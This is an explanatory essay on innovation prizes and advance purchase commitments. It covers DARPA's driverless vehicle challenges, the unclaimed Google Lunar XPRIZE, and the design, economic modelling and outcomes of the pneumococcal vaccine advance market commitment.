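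The contest drew 111 teams with 136 vehicles. MIT News' *Using prizes to spur innovation* (2012) describes the entrants as a mix of garage inventors, start-ups, families, universities and high schools, mostly using their own money or money from friends and relatives. Together they spent far more than the prize, and three teams each spent more than they could have won. Many said they entered for publicity, new markets or fun, and that winning was not an important motive.

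In economic models, the best prize is usually the one that produces a result with the least wasted effort, and by that standard a hundred teams working on the same problem looks very wasteful. Murray argues that duplication is tolerable when nobody knows what a good solution will look like, which is reasonable as long as the teams try different things. Theory and practice also differed over patents. Galasso, Mitchell and Virág (2018), in *A theory of grand innovation prizes*, later set out a model in which a prize winner can also hold a patent.

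Murray and colleagues also found that theorists had neglected the work of writing the rules and running the contest. The car prize began with one class of vehicle and one race, but the organisers later split the entrants into two divisions and added two races. Murray considers such changes almost inevitable. Kay advises sponsors never to change the rules after the announcement, which is safer for entrants but assumes that the sponsor can foresee every problem. Balkinization's *Governing Innovation Prizes* (2014) says that a sponsor that may have to rewrite its rules midway will struggle to convince anyone that it will pay. Harrison's experience suggests that sponsors can reasonably add a race but should not add a condition after somebody has passed the test.

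The study covers one contest, and a survey of entrants cannot show how many would have built efficient cars without a prize. Its evidence on motives is more useful. If many entrants come for publicity, the sponsor has to pay for events that provide it.

### Driverless vehicles in the desert

Congress wanted a third of the armed forces' ground combat vehicles to operate without crews by 2015. To speed up the technology, the Defense Advanced Research Projects Agency (DARPA), the Pentagon's research arm, held the Grand Challenges in 2004 and 2005 and the Urban Challenge in 2007, and found out how much a contest could cost to run. The table is based on DARPA (2006), the agency's report to Congress, with the 2007 figures from Kay, The Register (2006) and Geo Week News' *DARPA Urban Challenge*.

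| | March 2004 | October 2005 | November 2007 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Course | 142 miles of desert | 132 miles of desert | 60 miles of mock city streets, with traffic |
| Time limit | 10 hours | 10 hours | 6 hours |
| Prize money | $1 million | $2 million | $2 million, $1 million and $500,000 |
| Applicants | 106 | 195 | 89 |
| Vehicles in the final | 15 | 23 | 11 |
| Finishers | None | 5, of which 4 within the limit | 6 |
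| Best result | About 7 miles | Stanford University, 6 hours 53 minutes | Carnegie Mellon University, first place |

In DARPA's 2004 contest for driverless vehicles, one vehicle hit a fence, another went into reverse after encountering sagebrush, and several never moved. DARPA did not award the $1 million prize. The next day it announced another contest for the autumn of 2005 (DARPA 2014), and it later doubled the prize.

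Nineteen months after the first contest, nearly every vehicle in the final travelled further than the best one had in 2004. The courses differed, so the distances are not exactly comparable, but an increase from 7 miles to 132 is too large for the course to explain. The vehicles were mechanically capable of the whole route. Most of the improvement came from software that could tell drivable ground from obstacles.

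DARPA repeated the contest, which gave the losers of 2004 a reason to keep working. They already had a vehicle and knew how it had failed, so they needed to spend less than a newcomer. Thirty-five teams applied again. Carnegie Mellon's team, which had gone furthest in 2004, entered two vehicles and came second and third.

The second contest also gave newcomers time to prepare. Stanford's team, which won it by 11 minutes, formed in July 2004, four months after the first contest. Because the date was fixed, every team had to test a complete vehicle by the same day. DARPA published each team's technical paper so that others could learn from it. It revealed the exact route only two hours before the start, so teams could not prepare for particular bends. Nobody can say how much of the progress came from the fixed date, how much from the bigger prize, and how much from better sensors and computers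 that were coming anyway.

The 2005 contest cost DARPA $7.8 million to run, almost four times the prize. Its staff watched 136 videos and visited 118 teams before choosing 43 for a week of trials. Teams that did well on a short test course during these visits also tended to do well in the desert. DARPA could therefore identify strong teams fairly cheaply, but only after they had built their vehicles.

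For the 2007 Urban Challenge, DARPA set aside $12 million to give 11 qualified teams up to $1 million each in advance, depending on their performance. The prizes totaled $3.5 million. Leading vehicles in the earlier contests had cost well over $1 million, much of it in donated equipment, and Kay reports that the advance money kept some of the best smaller teams in the competition. The Urban Challenge was therefore mostly push funding with a prize at the end, much like the Board of Longitude's support for Harrison.

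### The Moon prize that nobody won

In September 2007 the X Prize Foundation, now called XPRIZE, and Google offered $20 million to the first private team to land a craft on the Moon, move it 500 metres and send back images and data. Further prizes brought the total to $30 million. SlashGear's *Google Lunar XPRIZE Deadline Missed (For Real This Time)* gives the original deadline as 2014. The organisers extended it several times, finally to 31 March 2018. In January 2018 they announced that none of the five remaining teams would launch in time, and the grand prize expired.

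XPRIZE blamed the difficulty of raising money, along with technical and regulatory problems. The sums involved make the fundraising difficulty easy to believe. SpaceIL, an Israeli non-profit among the five finalists, spent about $100 million on its mission, most of it from donors. Kay cites a rule of thumb that a prize should cover a quarter to a third of the expected cost. The Ansari prize did, and the Google prize came close, at about a fifth. But Rutan needed about $20 million beyond the prize, which one enthusiast could supply, while a Moon team needed about $80 million beyond it. A company cannot easily borrow against a prize it may not win, and in 2007 a private lander had few obvious customers.

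Teams also depended on rockets they did not control. Moon Express, an American finalist, had booked a small new rocket from Rocket Lab. The rocket reached orbit in January 2018, but GeekWire reported that Moon Express was not ready to use it. The Japanese team Hakuto had arranged for its rover to travel on the lander of an Indian rival, TeamIndus, so when TeamIndus could not launch, two of the five finalists were out.

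Each extension kept the teams competing, and the prize would probably have achieved less if it had expired in 2014. But the extensions also made the next deadline less believable, which gave teams less reason to hurry and penalised any that had spent extra to be on time. Diamandis had written that people lose interest in a prize after about eight years, and this one lasted more than ten. DARPA handled its own failure better, because it ended its first contest on the promised date and then offered a new, larger prize.

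No team won the Moon prize, so Google kept its $20 million, as the funder of a prize should when nobody wins. The organisers had already paid out more than $6 million for milestones. XPRIZE argued that if all its contests had winners, it would not be setting hard enough targets. That is fair from the funder's point of view, but an unclaimed prize still costs other people money. By the time the contest ended, the teams and their owners had raised more than $300 million from investors, sponsors and government contracts.

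The lack of a winner did not by itself show whether the task was impossible, the prize too small or the time too short. SpaceIL reached the Moon in April 2019, a year after the deadline, but its lander crashed. XPRIZE still gave SpaceIL $1 million. ispace, the company behind Hakuto, crashed landers in 2023 and 2025. Astrobotic, an American company that had left the contest in 2016, launched a lander in January 2024, but it leaked propellant and never attempted to land.

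### How much the contests changed

The review *Innovation inducement prizes* identifies the main problem in judging such contests as estimating what would have happened without them. Challenge Works (2026), a British organisation that designs prizes, acknowledges that systematic evidence on their causal effect is "still emerging", partly because every prize is different. The question matters more now than it did in 2004 because XPRIZE has since run larger contests, including one for carbon removal, and other sponsors have offered prizes for AI research.

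The driverless vehicle contests offer the best case for a lasting effect. Google started a self-driving car project in 2009 under Sebastian Thrun, who had led Stanford's team, and recruited Chris Urmson, a leader of Carnegie Mellon's. The project became Waymo, which by 2026 was selling hundreds of thousands of driverless rides a week in American cities. Team DAD, an entrant in 2005, managed only 26 miles but had built a spinning laser sensor with 64 beams. The team founder's company, Velodyne, sold the sensor to other teams for the 2007 contest and later to much of the industry. Because the industry drew on people and equipment from the contests, the contests probably brought driverless cars forward.

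It is less clear how far DARPA's contests advanced self-driving vehicles. Carnegie Mellon had worked on them since the 1980s, and Kay notes that the contests were a small part of DARPA's own research in the field. Waymo needed more than a decade of Google's money after the last contest. The armed forces, for whom DARPA held the contests, fell far short of their target for 2015.

Private spaceflight grew too, but its connection with the Ansari prize is weaker. XPRIZE's *Launching A Brand New $2 Billion Private Space Industry* credits the contest with far more than its direct results support. The Space Review's *How to Make a Spaceship* pointed out in 2016 that no commercial suborbital craft had carried anyone into space in the twelve years since SpaceShipOne's last flight. Rutan said he was "surprised and disappointed". Virgin Galactic had planned to start flights in 2007, but it lost a pilot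 in a crash in 2014 and did not fly its first tourists until 2023. They did not reach the prize's height of 100 kilometres. The company stopped flying in 2024 to build new ships. Jeff Bezos's Blue Origin began carrying passengers in 2021, then announced in January 2026 that it would pause these flights for at least two years.

Bezos was planning a space company before anyone won the prize. When Diamandis asked him for sponsorship in 1999, he realised that Bezos was saving his money for his own venture. Elon Musk also turned Diamandis down, and founded the rocket company SpaceX in 2002. The prize more plausibly deserves some credit for Virgin Galactic, which licensed the winning design, and for prompting regulators to act. Rutan's company received the world's first licence for a crewed suborbital rocket flight.

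No prize team landed on the Moon, but two private companies that had not entered Google's contest later did. Intuitive Machines landed a craft in February 2024, though it tipped over, and Firefly Aerospace landed one upright in March 2025. NASA paid each company roughly $100 million to carry the agency's instruments, about five times the Google prize. XPRIZE counts more than $300 million in NASA contracts won by its former teams, and the contest may well have helped them become credible bidders. Unlike the prize, though, the contracts provided a customer willing to pay close to the cost of the trip.

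## The pneumococcal vaccine commitment: how the contract worked

A malaria vaccine would have hundreds of millions of users, but most of them could pay very little. In two papers first circulated in 2000, Michael Kremer proposed that donors promise to buy vaccines for malaria, tuberculosis and HIV if anyone developed them. In *Creating Markets for New Vaccines Part I*, Kremer (2001) wrote that government-directed programmes may suit basic research. For the later stages he preferred to pay only for success, because companies would then choose the projects they expected to work.

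The second paper, Kremer's *Creating Markets for New Vaccines Part II*, dealt with whether a company can trust the sponsor to pay after the company has spent its research money. It argued that, with sound legal wording, this trust depends mainly on the rules for eligibility and pricing, and much less on whether the money sits in a separate account.

Kremer and Rachel Glennerster developed the proposal in their 2004 book *Strong Medicine*. A working group at the Center for Global Development, a Washington think tank, then worked out how to turn it into a contract. In its 2005 report, *Making Markets for Vaccines*, the group coined the term "advance market commitment" to distinguish the idea from a guarantee of sales. Donors would promise a price, but the supplier would make sales only if countries wanted the vaccine.

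The Center for Global Development group suggested paying $15 per treatment for 200 million malaria treatments, or $3 billion in all. After that, the supplier would have to keep selling at a much lower price. The group based the $3 billion on the sales of existing commercial medicines, since companies had been willing to invest for revenue of that size. This avoided guessing the research cost of a vaccine that nobody had invented, but $3 billion could be too little for a hard vaccine and far too much for an easy one. Light (2005), in *Making Practical Markets for Vaccines*, considered the group's report poor advice and described the plan as matching what big companies earn from major Western drugs. Ridley and colleagues' later figure for malaria, about $2 billion alongside grants, is of the same order.

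### Why donors chose a vaccine already in trials

In December 2005 the Italian government gave the G7 finance ministers a list of six possible targets: HIV, malaria, tuberculosis, rotavirus, pneumococcal disease and cervical cancer. A committee of 13 independent experts chose among them. Cernuschi, Furrer and colleagues (2011), in *Pneumococcal Advance Market Commitment*, report that the committee unanimously picked pneumococcal disease in February 2006. The disease causes pneumonia and meningitis, and the World Health Organization (WHO) estimated that it killed more than 700,000 young children a year in developing countries.

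One pneumococcal vaccine already protected against the strains common in rich countries, and others that covered the strains of poorer countries were in late trials. The committee wanted to save lives and to find out quickly whether the mechanism worked. It also recommended a commitment for a malaria vaccine, to test whether such an offer could draw companies into early research, but donors went ahead only with the pneumococcal commitment.

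Kremer and colleagues think politics favours targets that are close to completion, like the pneumococcal vaccine. A company with a nearly finished product has more reason to lobby than one with an early idea, and politicians get little credit for a vaccine that arrives after they leave office. The researchers suggest launching several commitments together, some for near targets and some for distant ones.

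Because the donors chose pneumococcal vaccines, their commitment had to pay mainly for factories. Companies had already done most of the research and expected to sell the vaccines in rich countries. But they might build too little capacity to supply poor countries as well, leaving children there to wait a decade or more, as they had for earlier vaccines.

### The terms

Italy, Britain, Canada, Russia, Norway and the Gates Foundation pledged $1.5 billion in 2007 and signed the legal agreements in June 2009. The World Bank took the pledges onto its balance sheet, so suppliers did not have to worry about whether each donor would pay. Gavi, an alliance that finances vaccines for poor countries, ran the scheme, and UNICEF, the United Nations children's agency, bought the doses.

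Gavi's *Advance Market Commitment Procedures Memorandum* (2011) contains the product specification. A vaccine had to cover at least 60% of the strains causing serious disease in the target region, including three named strains especially common in poor countries. It had to work in children under two, need no more than three doses in the first year of life, and last at least 24 months in a refrigerator. It also had to pass WHO's quality review.

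An independent committee decided whether each vaccine met the specification. Manufacturers could not appeal, and they had to accept that the committee might reject a vaccine even if it met the conditions. However, the committee could only relax the specification, never tighten it, so it could not add requirements after a vaccine had passed, as the Board of Longitude had done with Harrison.

UNICEF then invited offers, based on a forecast of demand. Each manufacturer stated how many doses a year it would supply, from what date and at what tail price. UNICEF weighed the price, the production plan and the manufacturer's record, and it could award less than the forecast to leave room for other suppliers. Any company with a suitable vaccine could apply, but UNICEF decided how much each one would sell.

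The drug companies GlaxoSmithKline (GSK) and Pfizer signed the first two contracts in March 2010, each for 30 million doses a year. The table shows how the terms in Gavi's *Deed of Amendment and Restatement* (2011) apply to a contract of that size.

| Term | General rule | For 30 million doses a year |
|---|---|---|
| Length of supply | At least 10 years, after up to 5 years to build capacity | 300 million doses |
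| Share of the $1.5 billion fund | Annual doses promised, divided by 200 million | 15%, or $225 million |
| Early price | $7 a dose until the supplier has used up its share | About 64 million doses |
| Tail price | No more than $3.50 a dose, subject to review for inflation | About 236 million doses |
| Guaranteed purchases | 20%, 15% and 10% of a year's promised supply in the first three years | 6 million, 4.5 million and 3 million doses |

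The 200 million in the formula was the yearly demand Gavi expected once most eligible countries had introduced the vaccine. A supplier that promised 30 million doses a year, 15% of that demand, could collect 15% of the fund, or $225 million. At a top-up of $3.50 a dose, that would cover about 64 million doses, a little over two years' supply if UNICEF bought the full quantity every year. Over ten years, the supplier's total revenue would be 300 million × $3.50 + $225 million = $1,275 million, an average of $4.25 a dose.

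Paying the top-up early made it worth more to the supplier. At a 10% discount rate, $225 million paid as quickly as the contract allowed would be worth about $194 million when deliveries began, compared with $138 million if it were spread evenly over ten years. A supplier could also offer a tail price below $3.50 without losing any of its share of the top-up money, because the early price stayed at $7. At a tail price of $2, it would collect the full $225 million as a $5 top-up on 45 million doses.

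The fund paid only the top-up. Gavi's *How it works* explains that the rest of the price came from Gavi's ordinary budget and a contribution by each country. Two billion doses over ten years at $3.50 would cost $7 billion, more than four times the fund. The donors' binding pledge therefore covered less than a fifth of what the suppliers together could earn, including the top-up.

UNICEF guaranteed to buy only 13.5 million of the 300 million doses, less than half of one year's supply. After that it could buy as many or as few as it chose. Dalberg's *The Advance Market Commitment for Pneumococcal Vaccines* (2013), an evaluation that Gavi commissioned, called the guarantees relatively weak in purely financial and legal terms. People involved told Dalberg that the commitment still created momentum that helped Gavi raise the remaining money. That may be true, but a company deciding in 2009 whether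 to build a plant had to trust that Gavi would raise it.

If UNICEF's yearly forecast fell below the promised quantity, the supplier could deliver less without penalty. If the supplier failed to confirm its capacity at least three months before deliveries were due to start, the contract ended automatically. Gavi and the World Bank also promised that, while the offer was open, they would not buy pneumococcal vaccines for these countries on terms more generous to the manufacturer, so a company could not gain by holding out for a better deal.

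### Why a company would build too little

The $1.5 billion could have paid a simple subsidy on each dose until it ran out, which was the design donors started with. Three members of the expert group that advised them to change it later set out the reasons in a formal model. Kremer, Levin and Snyder (2020), in *Designing Advance Market Commitments for New Vaccines*, begin with one firm and one donor. The donor announces its terms, the firm builds a plant, and the two then bargain over the price, which exposes the firm to hold-up. The model uses these quantities:

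- *Q* is the number of doses a year that the plant can make.
- *c* is the cost of making one dose.
- *κ* is the yearly cost of having the capacity to make one more dose a year, which is the interest on the money spent to build it.
- *P(Q)* is the most the donor would pay for one more dose a year when it already gets *Q*. It falls as *Q* rises.
- *β* is the firm's bargaining power, meaning the share of the gains from trade that it keeps, between 0 and 1.

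If the donor owned the plant, it would add capacity until one more dose was worth exactly what it cost:

*P(Q) = c + κ*

An independent firm pays the whole of *κ* but keeps only a share *β* of the gain from the extra dose, *P(Q) − c*. It stops building when *β[P(Q) − c] = κ*, or

*P(Q) = c + κ/β*

Suppose that *c* and *κ* are both $1 and the firm keeps a quarter of the gains. The first dose is worth $6 to the donor, and the value falls by 2 cents with every further million doses a year. A donor that owned the plant would add capacity until a dose was worth $2, which gives 200 million doses a year. The firm stops at 50 million, when a dose is still worth $5, even though each of the other 150 million doses would be worth more than it cost. If the firm could keep only a fifth of the gains, it would build nothing.

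### Why a plain subsidy does not help

In the donors' first design, they put a sum *F* into a fund that earns interest at a rate *r*. The fund pays the supplier a subsidy of *s* on each dose until the money runs out at time *T*. The value of all the payments, discounted to the start, equals the fund:

*F = (sQ/r)(1 − e^(−rT))*

A bigger plant collects more each year, but it empties the fund sooner, and the two effects cancel exactly. The firm's expected profit is

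*profit without the fund + βF*

The second term does not contain *Q*, so the firm benefits from the money but has no reason to build a bigger plant to get it. Capacity stays at 50 million doses.

On the pilot's figures, a single supplier could collect the fund's full value even with a small plant. With a $1.5 billion fund earning 5% interest and a subsidy of $3.50 per dose, a plant making 200 million doses a year would empty the fund in about 2.3 years, while one making 30 million would take 25 years. Because the unspent balance would keep growing, both would collect payments with a present value of $1.5 billion. In the model, however, the supplier would keep only a share *β* of that value, because the donor would expect the subsidy and bargain for a lower price.

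The cancellation is exact only if the fund earns interest at the firm's own discount rate and never expires. A company would prefer to be paid sooner if it discounts at 10%, or if the fund has a fixed size or a closing date. In any of these cases, a plain subsidy gives the company a weak reason to build. A permanent subsidy would also work, since selling a dose today would no longer use up tomorrow's subsidy, but few donors can promise that.

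The separate account matters much more in this model than Kremer suggested in 2000. If unspent money went back to the donor, the donor would count every subsidy payment as its own expense when it bargained over the price. Any gain to the firm from the subsidy would then be a loss to the donor, so the plain design would add no incentive.

### Tying the fund to capacity

The expert group recommended a change that donors adopted. Instead of letting any supplier draw on the whole fund, they set a target quantity, written *q̂* in the model, and let each supplier collect only the fraction *Q/q̂*. Expected profit becomes

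*profit without the fund + βF × Q/q̂*

Now the second term rises with *Q*. The firm builds until

*P(Q) = c + κ/β − rF/q̂*

The last term works like a cut in the firm's costs. In the pilot, *F/q̂* was $1.5 billion divided by 200 million, so each extra dose a company promised to supply per year entitled it to another $7.50 of subsidy. A company that promised 60 million doses a year instead of 30 million could collect $450 million instead of $225 million.

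The table works out the numerical example under different designs, with interest at 5%.

| Arrangement | Fund | Capacity built, in doses a year |
|---|---|---|
| No advance offer | None | 50 million |
| Plain subsidy until the fund runs out | $1.5 billion | 50 million |
| Fund shared in proportion to capacity, at the size best for the donor | $7.0 billion | 160 million |
| Payment only if the firm supplies 200 million doses a year | $4.5 billion | 200 million |

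The funds are large because a firm that keeps a quarter of each subsidy dollar needs four dollars of subsidy to gain one. The donor gets the other three dollars back through lower prices.

Sharing the fund by capacity costs more and achieves less than the all-or-nothing contract in the last row. The donor pays the same rate for every dose of capacity, including the 50 million that the firm would have built without any offer. A higher rate would add capacity, but the donor would have to pay it on all the other doses too, so the donor stops at 160 million. The all-or-nothing contract, which economists call a forcing contract, avoids this by paying just enough to make the firm willing to build the full amount. Kremer and colleagues prove that no other contract the firm would accept is better for the donor.

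Their proof assumes that the donor knows the firm's costs and the right quantity. If the donor asks for too much or pays too little, the firm refuses and builds only the capacity it would have built without an offer, which is 50 million doses a year in the example. A proportional share is less sensitive to such errors, since each company can choose its own quantity, and it can cover several suppliers at once. That seems a good reason to have used it in the pilot, even though it is second best in theory.

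The pilot set each supplier's share of the money by the quantity it promised, but paid it out only as doses were delivered, so a company that failed to deliver would not collect. If a donor paid for the factory directly instead, the firm might take the money and then sell the building for another use, or put up a poor-quality one and abandon it.

### When only the company knows its costs

The expert group interviewed people in the industry and hired consultants but still struggled to narrow the range of plausible costs per dose. A company that can make a dose for $1 has an incentive to report that it costs $2.

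In the model, the donor offers a choice of two contracts, one meant for a low-cost firm and one for a high-cost firm. In the numerical example, a dose costs either $1 or $2 to make, with equal probability. If the donor knew which, it would ask a low-cost firm for 200 million doses a year and a high-cost firm for 150 million. Since it doesn't know, it has to leave the low-cost firm enough profit that the firm gains nothing by claiming high costs. The more doses the high-cost contract covers, the more the low-cost firm would gain from that claim, so the donor cuts that contract to about 138 million doses a year. The low-cost firm still makes about $34 million a year, compared with $6 million if the donor had known its costs.

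The donor thus accepts getting a smaller supply if costs turn out high and overpaying the firm if they turn out low. If costs are later found to be low, people can call the profit a giveaway, as critics of the pilot did. But the donor could reduce that profit only by cutting supply further in the high-cost case, which would leave more children unprotected.

In the pilot, donors offered everyone the same formula and $3.50 cap. They wanted both GSK and Pfizer to take part, although the companies used different technologies and probably had different costs. Dalberg simulated the decision using what the designers knew at the time, and estimated a 60% chance that a manufacturer with costs in the high part of the range would take part at $3.50. A cap high enough to attract the higher-cost producer was bound to be generous to the other. Separate contracts might have cost less, but donors did not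 want to appear to favour either company.

### One supplier or several

Kremer and Glennerster had intended the reward mainly for one successful developer. They wanted above all to get a vaccine where none existed, and relied on the capped tail price to keep it affordable afterwards. The pilot's sponsors wanted several suppliers because they expected this to hold down long-run prices through competition and to protect countries if one factory failed.

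Competition also affects capacity. In the model with several firms, each firm receives its average contribution to the total, across every order in which the donor and the firms could join. A firm therefore earns something for doses that partly replace a rival's, which encourages it to build capacity. In the numerical example with equal bargaining power, a single supplier would build capacity for 150 million doses a year, while two would build 180 million between them. Two or more firms always build more in total than one would, although in unusual cases adding another firm to that group reduces total capacity.

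Kremer and colleagues find that, however many firms there are, a plain subsidy still adds no capacity, while sharing the fund by capacity does. The first result depends heavily on their model of bargaining, which in effect splits the value of the fund equally, regardless of what each firm builds. If the money went to whoever shipped first, a firm with a bigger plant would take more of it from its rivals, so a plain subsidy could lead firms to compete by building more capacity. In the paper's introduction, they acknowledge that intense competition might make the plain design work. But only two companies were close to a finished vaccine, so the donors had little reason to count on such competition.

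For a vaccine that still needs years of research, sharing the reward is expensive. If a donor reserves half of a $3 billion fund for later entrants, the first developer can expect only $1.5 billion, and the donor would have to double the fund to restore the original incentive. Rewarding a single winner avoids that cost, but the donor then needs a long contract that holds the price down and penalises interruptions in supply. Such contracts are hard to write and enforce. A single winner makes the most sense when the main worry is that nobody will succeed.

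The pilot fell between the two approaches. In *Advance market commitment for pneumococcal vaccines*, Cernuschi, Furrer and colleagues point out that a single fund was meant both to get GSK and Pfizer to expand quickly and to encourage newer manufacturers to develop their own vaccines. Since all of them competed for the same money on the same terms, it could run out before a newcomer entered the market. Holding back part of the fund for later rounds reduced that risk but slowed expansion. Cernuschi and colleagues suggest separate commitments for the two groups, which would make the trade-off explicit.

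### When the product does not exist yet

A plain subsidy does not lead a company to build a larger factory, but it can persuade the company to do research. That decision depends on the total reward, so it does not matter that a small plant could collect as much of the subsidy as a large one. In the numerical example, the firm expects a profit of $125 million with no fund, so it would not start work on a vaccine that first needed $500 million of research. A $1.5 billion fund would persuade it to start, because its quarter share would cover the missing $375 million. The firm would still build capacity for only 50 million doses, so a donor that wanted both research and large-scale supply would also need to tie the money to capacity.

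A distant target is also harder to specify. Nobody in 2005 could list everything that would make a malaria vaccine useful, so a poor one might meet the written terms, and the donor might be tempted to accept it. If a fund holds $1.5 billion that it can release only when somebody buys vaccine, both sides gain by trading a useless product and dividing the money. If the firm took a quarter, it would receive $375 million without paying for any research, while a genuine research programme would only just break even.

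Kremer and colleagues propose that the recipient country make a small payment as a safeguard. A health ministry gains nothing from releasing the donor's money, so it will refuse to pay even a few cents for a vaccine that does not work. The firm then earns something only if it does the research. This safeguard mattered less in the pilot, because donors could read the trial results before they wrote the specification. A country may also turn down a good vaccine if its share is too high. *Market-driven, value-based, advance commitment (MVAC)*, a proposal for tuberculosis drugs in early development, instead adjusts the price to how much of the specification a drug meets.

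A distant target can be cheaper for the donor in one respect. Years before production, the company does not know its manufacturing costs either, so it cannot profit from hiding them. If the research is inexpensive, this can save the donor more than the research costs. Kremer and colleagues acknowledge elsewhere that the company has a different advantage with distant products, because it knows more than the donor about its chance of success.

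That chance does not appear in the formal model, where research always produces a vaccine if the firm pays for it. If the $500 million programme had a one in five chance of working, the firm would need to expect $2.5 billion if it succeeded. It would get $125 million of that without any fund. The rest would have to come from its quarter share of the fund, which would therefore need to be $9.5 billion instead of $1.5 billion. A firm with more bargaining power would need a smaller fund, and a research grant would reduce the figure further.

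## The pneumococcal vaccine commitment: what it achieved

In December 2010 Nicaragua became the first country to introduce a vaccine under the pneumococcal AMC. Yearly supply to the 73 eligible countries rose from 3 million doses in 2010 to about 150 million in 2016, and by the end of 2020 UNICEF had bought 1.16 billion doses. These figures appear in Gavi's *Mécanisme pilote de garantie de marché du vaccin conjugué contre le pneumocoque* (2021), the French edition of an evaluation conducted by the consultancy Dalberg as the pilot closed. Dalberg interviewed 71 people and reviewed more than 80 documents and data from Gavi and UNICEF. An earlier evaluation, Boston Consulting Group's *The Advance Market Commitment Pilot for Pneumococcal Vaccines* (2015), used similar methods halfway through the pilot.

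GSK told the evaluators that it had spent $400 million on extra capacity, and Pfizer reported spending more than $100 million. Both had planned part of this expansion before the pilot began, because they also wanted to sell in richer countries. Boston Consulting Group concluded that each company then expanded further in response to the AMC. That seems likely, but much of the evidence is the companies' own account of their decisions, and neither evaluation could determine how much they would have spent without the AMC.

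### Shortages and a late third supplier

The first tender, in 2010, was for 60 million doses a year, but countries soon wanted more than GSK and Pfizer could make. Nearly every country that hoped to introduce the vaccine in 2012 or 2013 had to wait, partly because supply was short, and Bangladesh and Nigeria waited more than a year. In 2013, production problems at GSK reduced supply by 14 million doses. The medical charity Médecins Sans Frontières (MSF) puts the shortfall at up to 29 million doses between 2012 and 2014. According to MSF's *Analysis and Critique of the Advance Market Commitment (AMC)* (2020), the shortage delayed the vaccine in 23 countries and left an estimated 26 million newborns without access to it.

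UNICEF's choices contributed to the shortage. In the first three rounds of contracts, it ordered less than its long-range forecast to save some of the fund for a third manufacturer. Boston Consulting Group found that GSK and Pfizer expanded less than they otherwise might have. The third manufacturer, the Serum Institute of India, did not arrive until 2020, five years later than expected, when the pilot was ending. Holding back orders to encourage competition therefore left children without vaccine in the early years.

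The forecasts also left GSK and Pfizer with excess stock. In every year except 2011, UNICEF planned to buy more doses than it shipped, sometimes because the companies supplied too few, but often because countries had not trained enough staff or found enough cold storage. Both companies began to rely on their own forecasts. Accurate forecasts matter more for an AMC than for an ordinary purchase, because UNICEF guaranteed to buy so few doses that companies had little else to help them decide how much to make.

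The table shows each supplier's position at the end of 2020. The later prices are for vials that hold several doses.

| Supplier | Share of the donors' fund | Price per dose in 2010 | Price per dose at the end of 2020 | Countries using its vaccine |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pfizer | $698 million | $3.50 | $2.90 | 50 |
| GSK | $540 million | $3.50 | $3.05 | 9 |
| Serum Institute | $75 million | Not yet on the market | $2.00 | 1 |

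Donors moved most of the remaining money, about $200 million, to Covid-19 vaccines and Gavi's ordinary pneumococcal programme. The Serum Institute's executive director complained that big companies had taken nearly everything and left "a few crumbs". One donor told Dalberg that Serum's entry was welcome but had never been an objective, and doubted that the company needed the subsidy. Others involved had expected a third supplier to bring prices down during the pilot. The donors had never settled which aim came first, so UNICEF reserved money for a new supplier without making its entry much more likely.

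### Coverage

By the end of 2020, 60 of the 73 countries had introduced the vaccine. The share of children vaccinated was lower. Kremer and colleagues calculate that nearly half the children in these countries received the full course in 2018. India, by far the largest of them, had started only in 2017, and in just five states.

Stop Pneumonia's *Pneumococcal Vaccine Scorecard* (2025) gives more recent figures, for 2024, for the 20 countries where higher coverage would save the most children, 13 of which can still get Gavi's support. Coverage ranged from zero in seven of them to 95%. Guinea and Viet Nam, both among the original 73, had still not introduced the vaccine by 2025. Raising coverage to 90% in all 20 countries would save about 120,000 children by 2030. Pfizer, GSK and the Serum Institute were still the only manufacturers with WHO approval.

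### What the 700,000 lives measure

Kremer and colleagues report that the vaccine saved an estimated 700,000 lives in the pilot's first decade. Gavi's second evaluation puts the number at 752,000 by the end of 2020. Modellers produce such figures by combining the number of children vaccinated with the vaccine's effectiveness and the burden of disease in each country. They then compare the result with a world in which those children got no pneumococcal vaccine.

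There is good evidence that the vaccine works. In Kenya, serious infections from the strains it covers fell by more than 90% among children under five. But it may prevent fewer deaths than the 7 million by 2030 that donors originally aimed for. The 2015 evaluation lowered the projection to just over 3 million, and the 2021 evaluation gave a range of 1.4 million to 2.6 million. Boston Consulting Group attributes its lower figure to new estimates of how many children the disease had been killing.

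None of these figures measures the effect of the AMC. Gavi decided in 2006 to offer the vaccine, before donors pledged the $1.5 billion, so many of the children would probably have received it anyway, perhaps later. By March 2015 Gavi had also contributed $1.18 billion from its ordinary budget, more than the $851 million from the AMC fund. Kremer and colleagues acknowledge that nobody knows when the vaccines would have come, or at what price, without the AMC.

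They argue that the AMC was still a good bet because the vaccine is so cheap for the health it brings. At the pilot's initial prices, the vaccine cost $83 for each disability-adjusted life year (DALY) it prevented, where one DALY is a year of healthy life lost to illness or early death. By the WHO standard they use, a treatment is highly cost-effective if it costs less per DALY prevented than a country's yearly income per person, which averaged $1,638 in the eligible countries in 2009.

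A rough calculation supports the argument. At $1,638 per DALY, the $1.31 billion the fund paid out would need to avert about 800,000 DALYs. According to the second evaluation, the vaccine had averted 50.5 million by 2020, so the AMC would need to account for less than 2% of the total. If donors could have averted DALYs elsewhere for much less than $1,638 each, the required share would be larger.

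### The comparison with rotavirus vaccine

To estimate how much the AMC sped up the vaccine's rollout, Kremer and colleagues compare the pneumococcal vaccine with one against rotavirus, which causes severe diarrhoea in young children. Gavi paid for both over roughly the same period, but only the pneumococcal vaccine had an AMC. For each vaccine, they divide coverage in the Gavi countries by coverage in the world, counting years from when any country first introduced it. Coverage in Gavi countries caught up with the world average almost five years faster for the pneumococcal vaccine than for the rotavirus vaccine.

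They then estimate how many infants would have missed the pneumococcal vaccine if it had caught up only as fast as the rotavirus vaccine. For each year,

*extra infants immunised = (pneumococcal ratio − rotavirus ratio) × world pneumococcal coverage × infants in Gavi countries*

Suppose that in some year the ratios are 0.9 and 0.4, world coverage of the pneumococcal vaccine is 40%, and the Gavi countries have 80 million infants. Then the number of extra children immunised is (0.9 − 0.4) × 0.4 × 80 million = 16 million. The actual figures give a total of 67 million extra children by 2018, nearly half of the 143 million immunised under the programme. At three doses per child and 0.063 DALYs averted per dose, that comes to more than 12 million DALYs.

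The second evaluation makes a similar comparison using lives saved. The pneumococcal vaccine saved 752,000 lives by 2020. It would have saved 288,000 if coverage had grown as slowly as it did for rotavirus vaccine, and 346,000 if coverage had grown as it did for an older vaccine against *Haemophilus influenzae* type b (Hib), another cause of meningitis and pneumonia.

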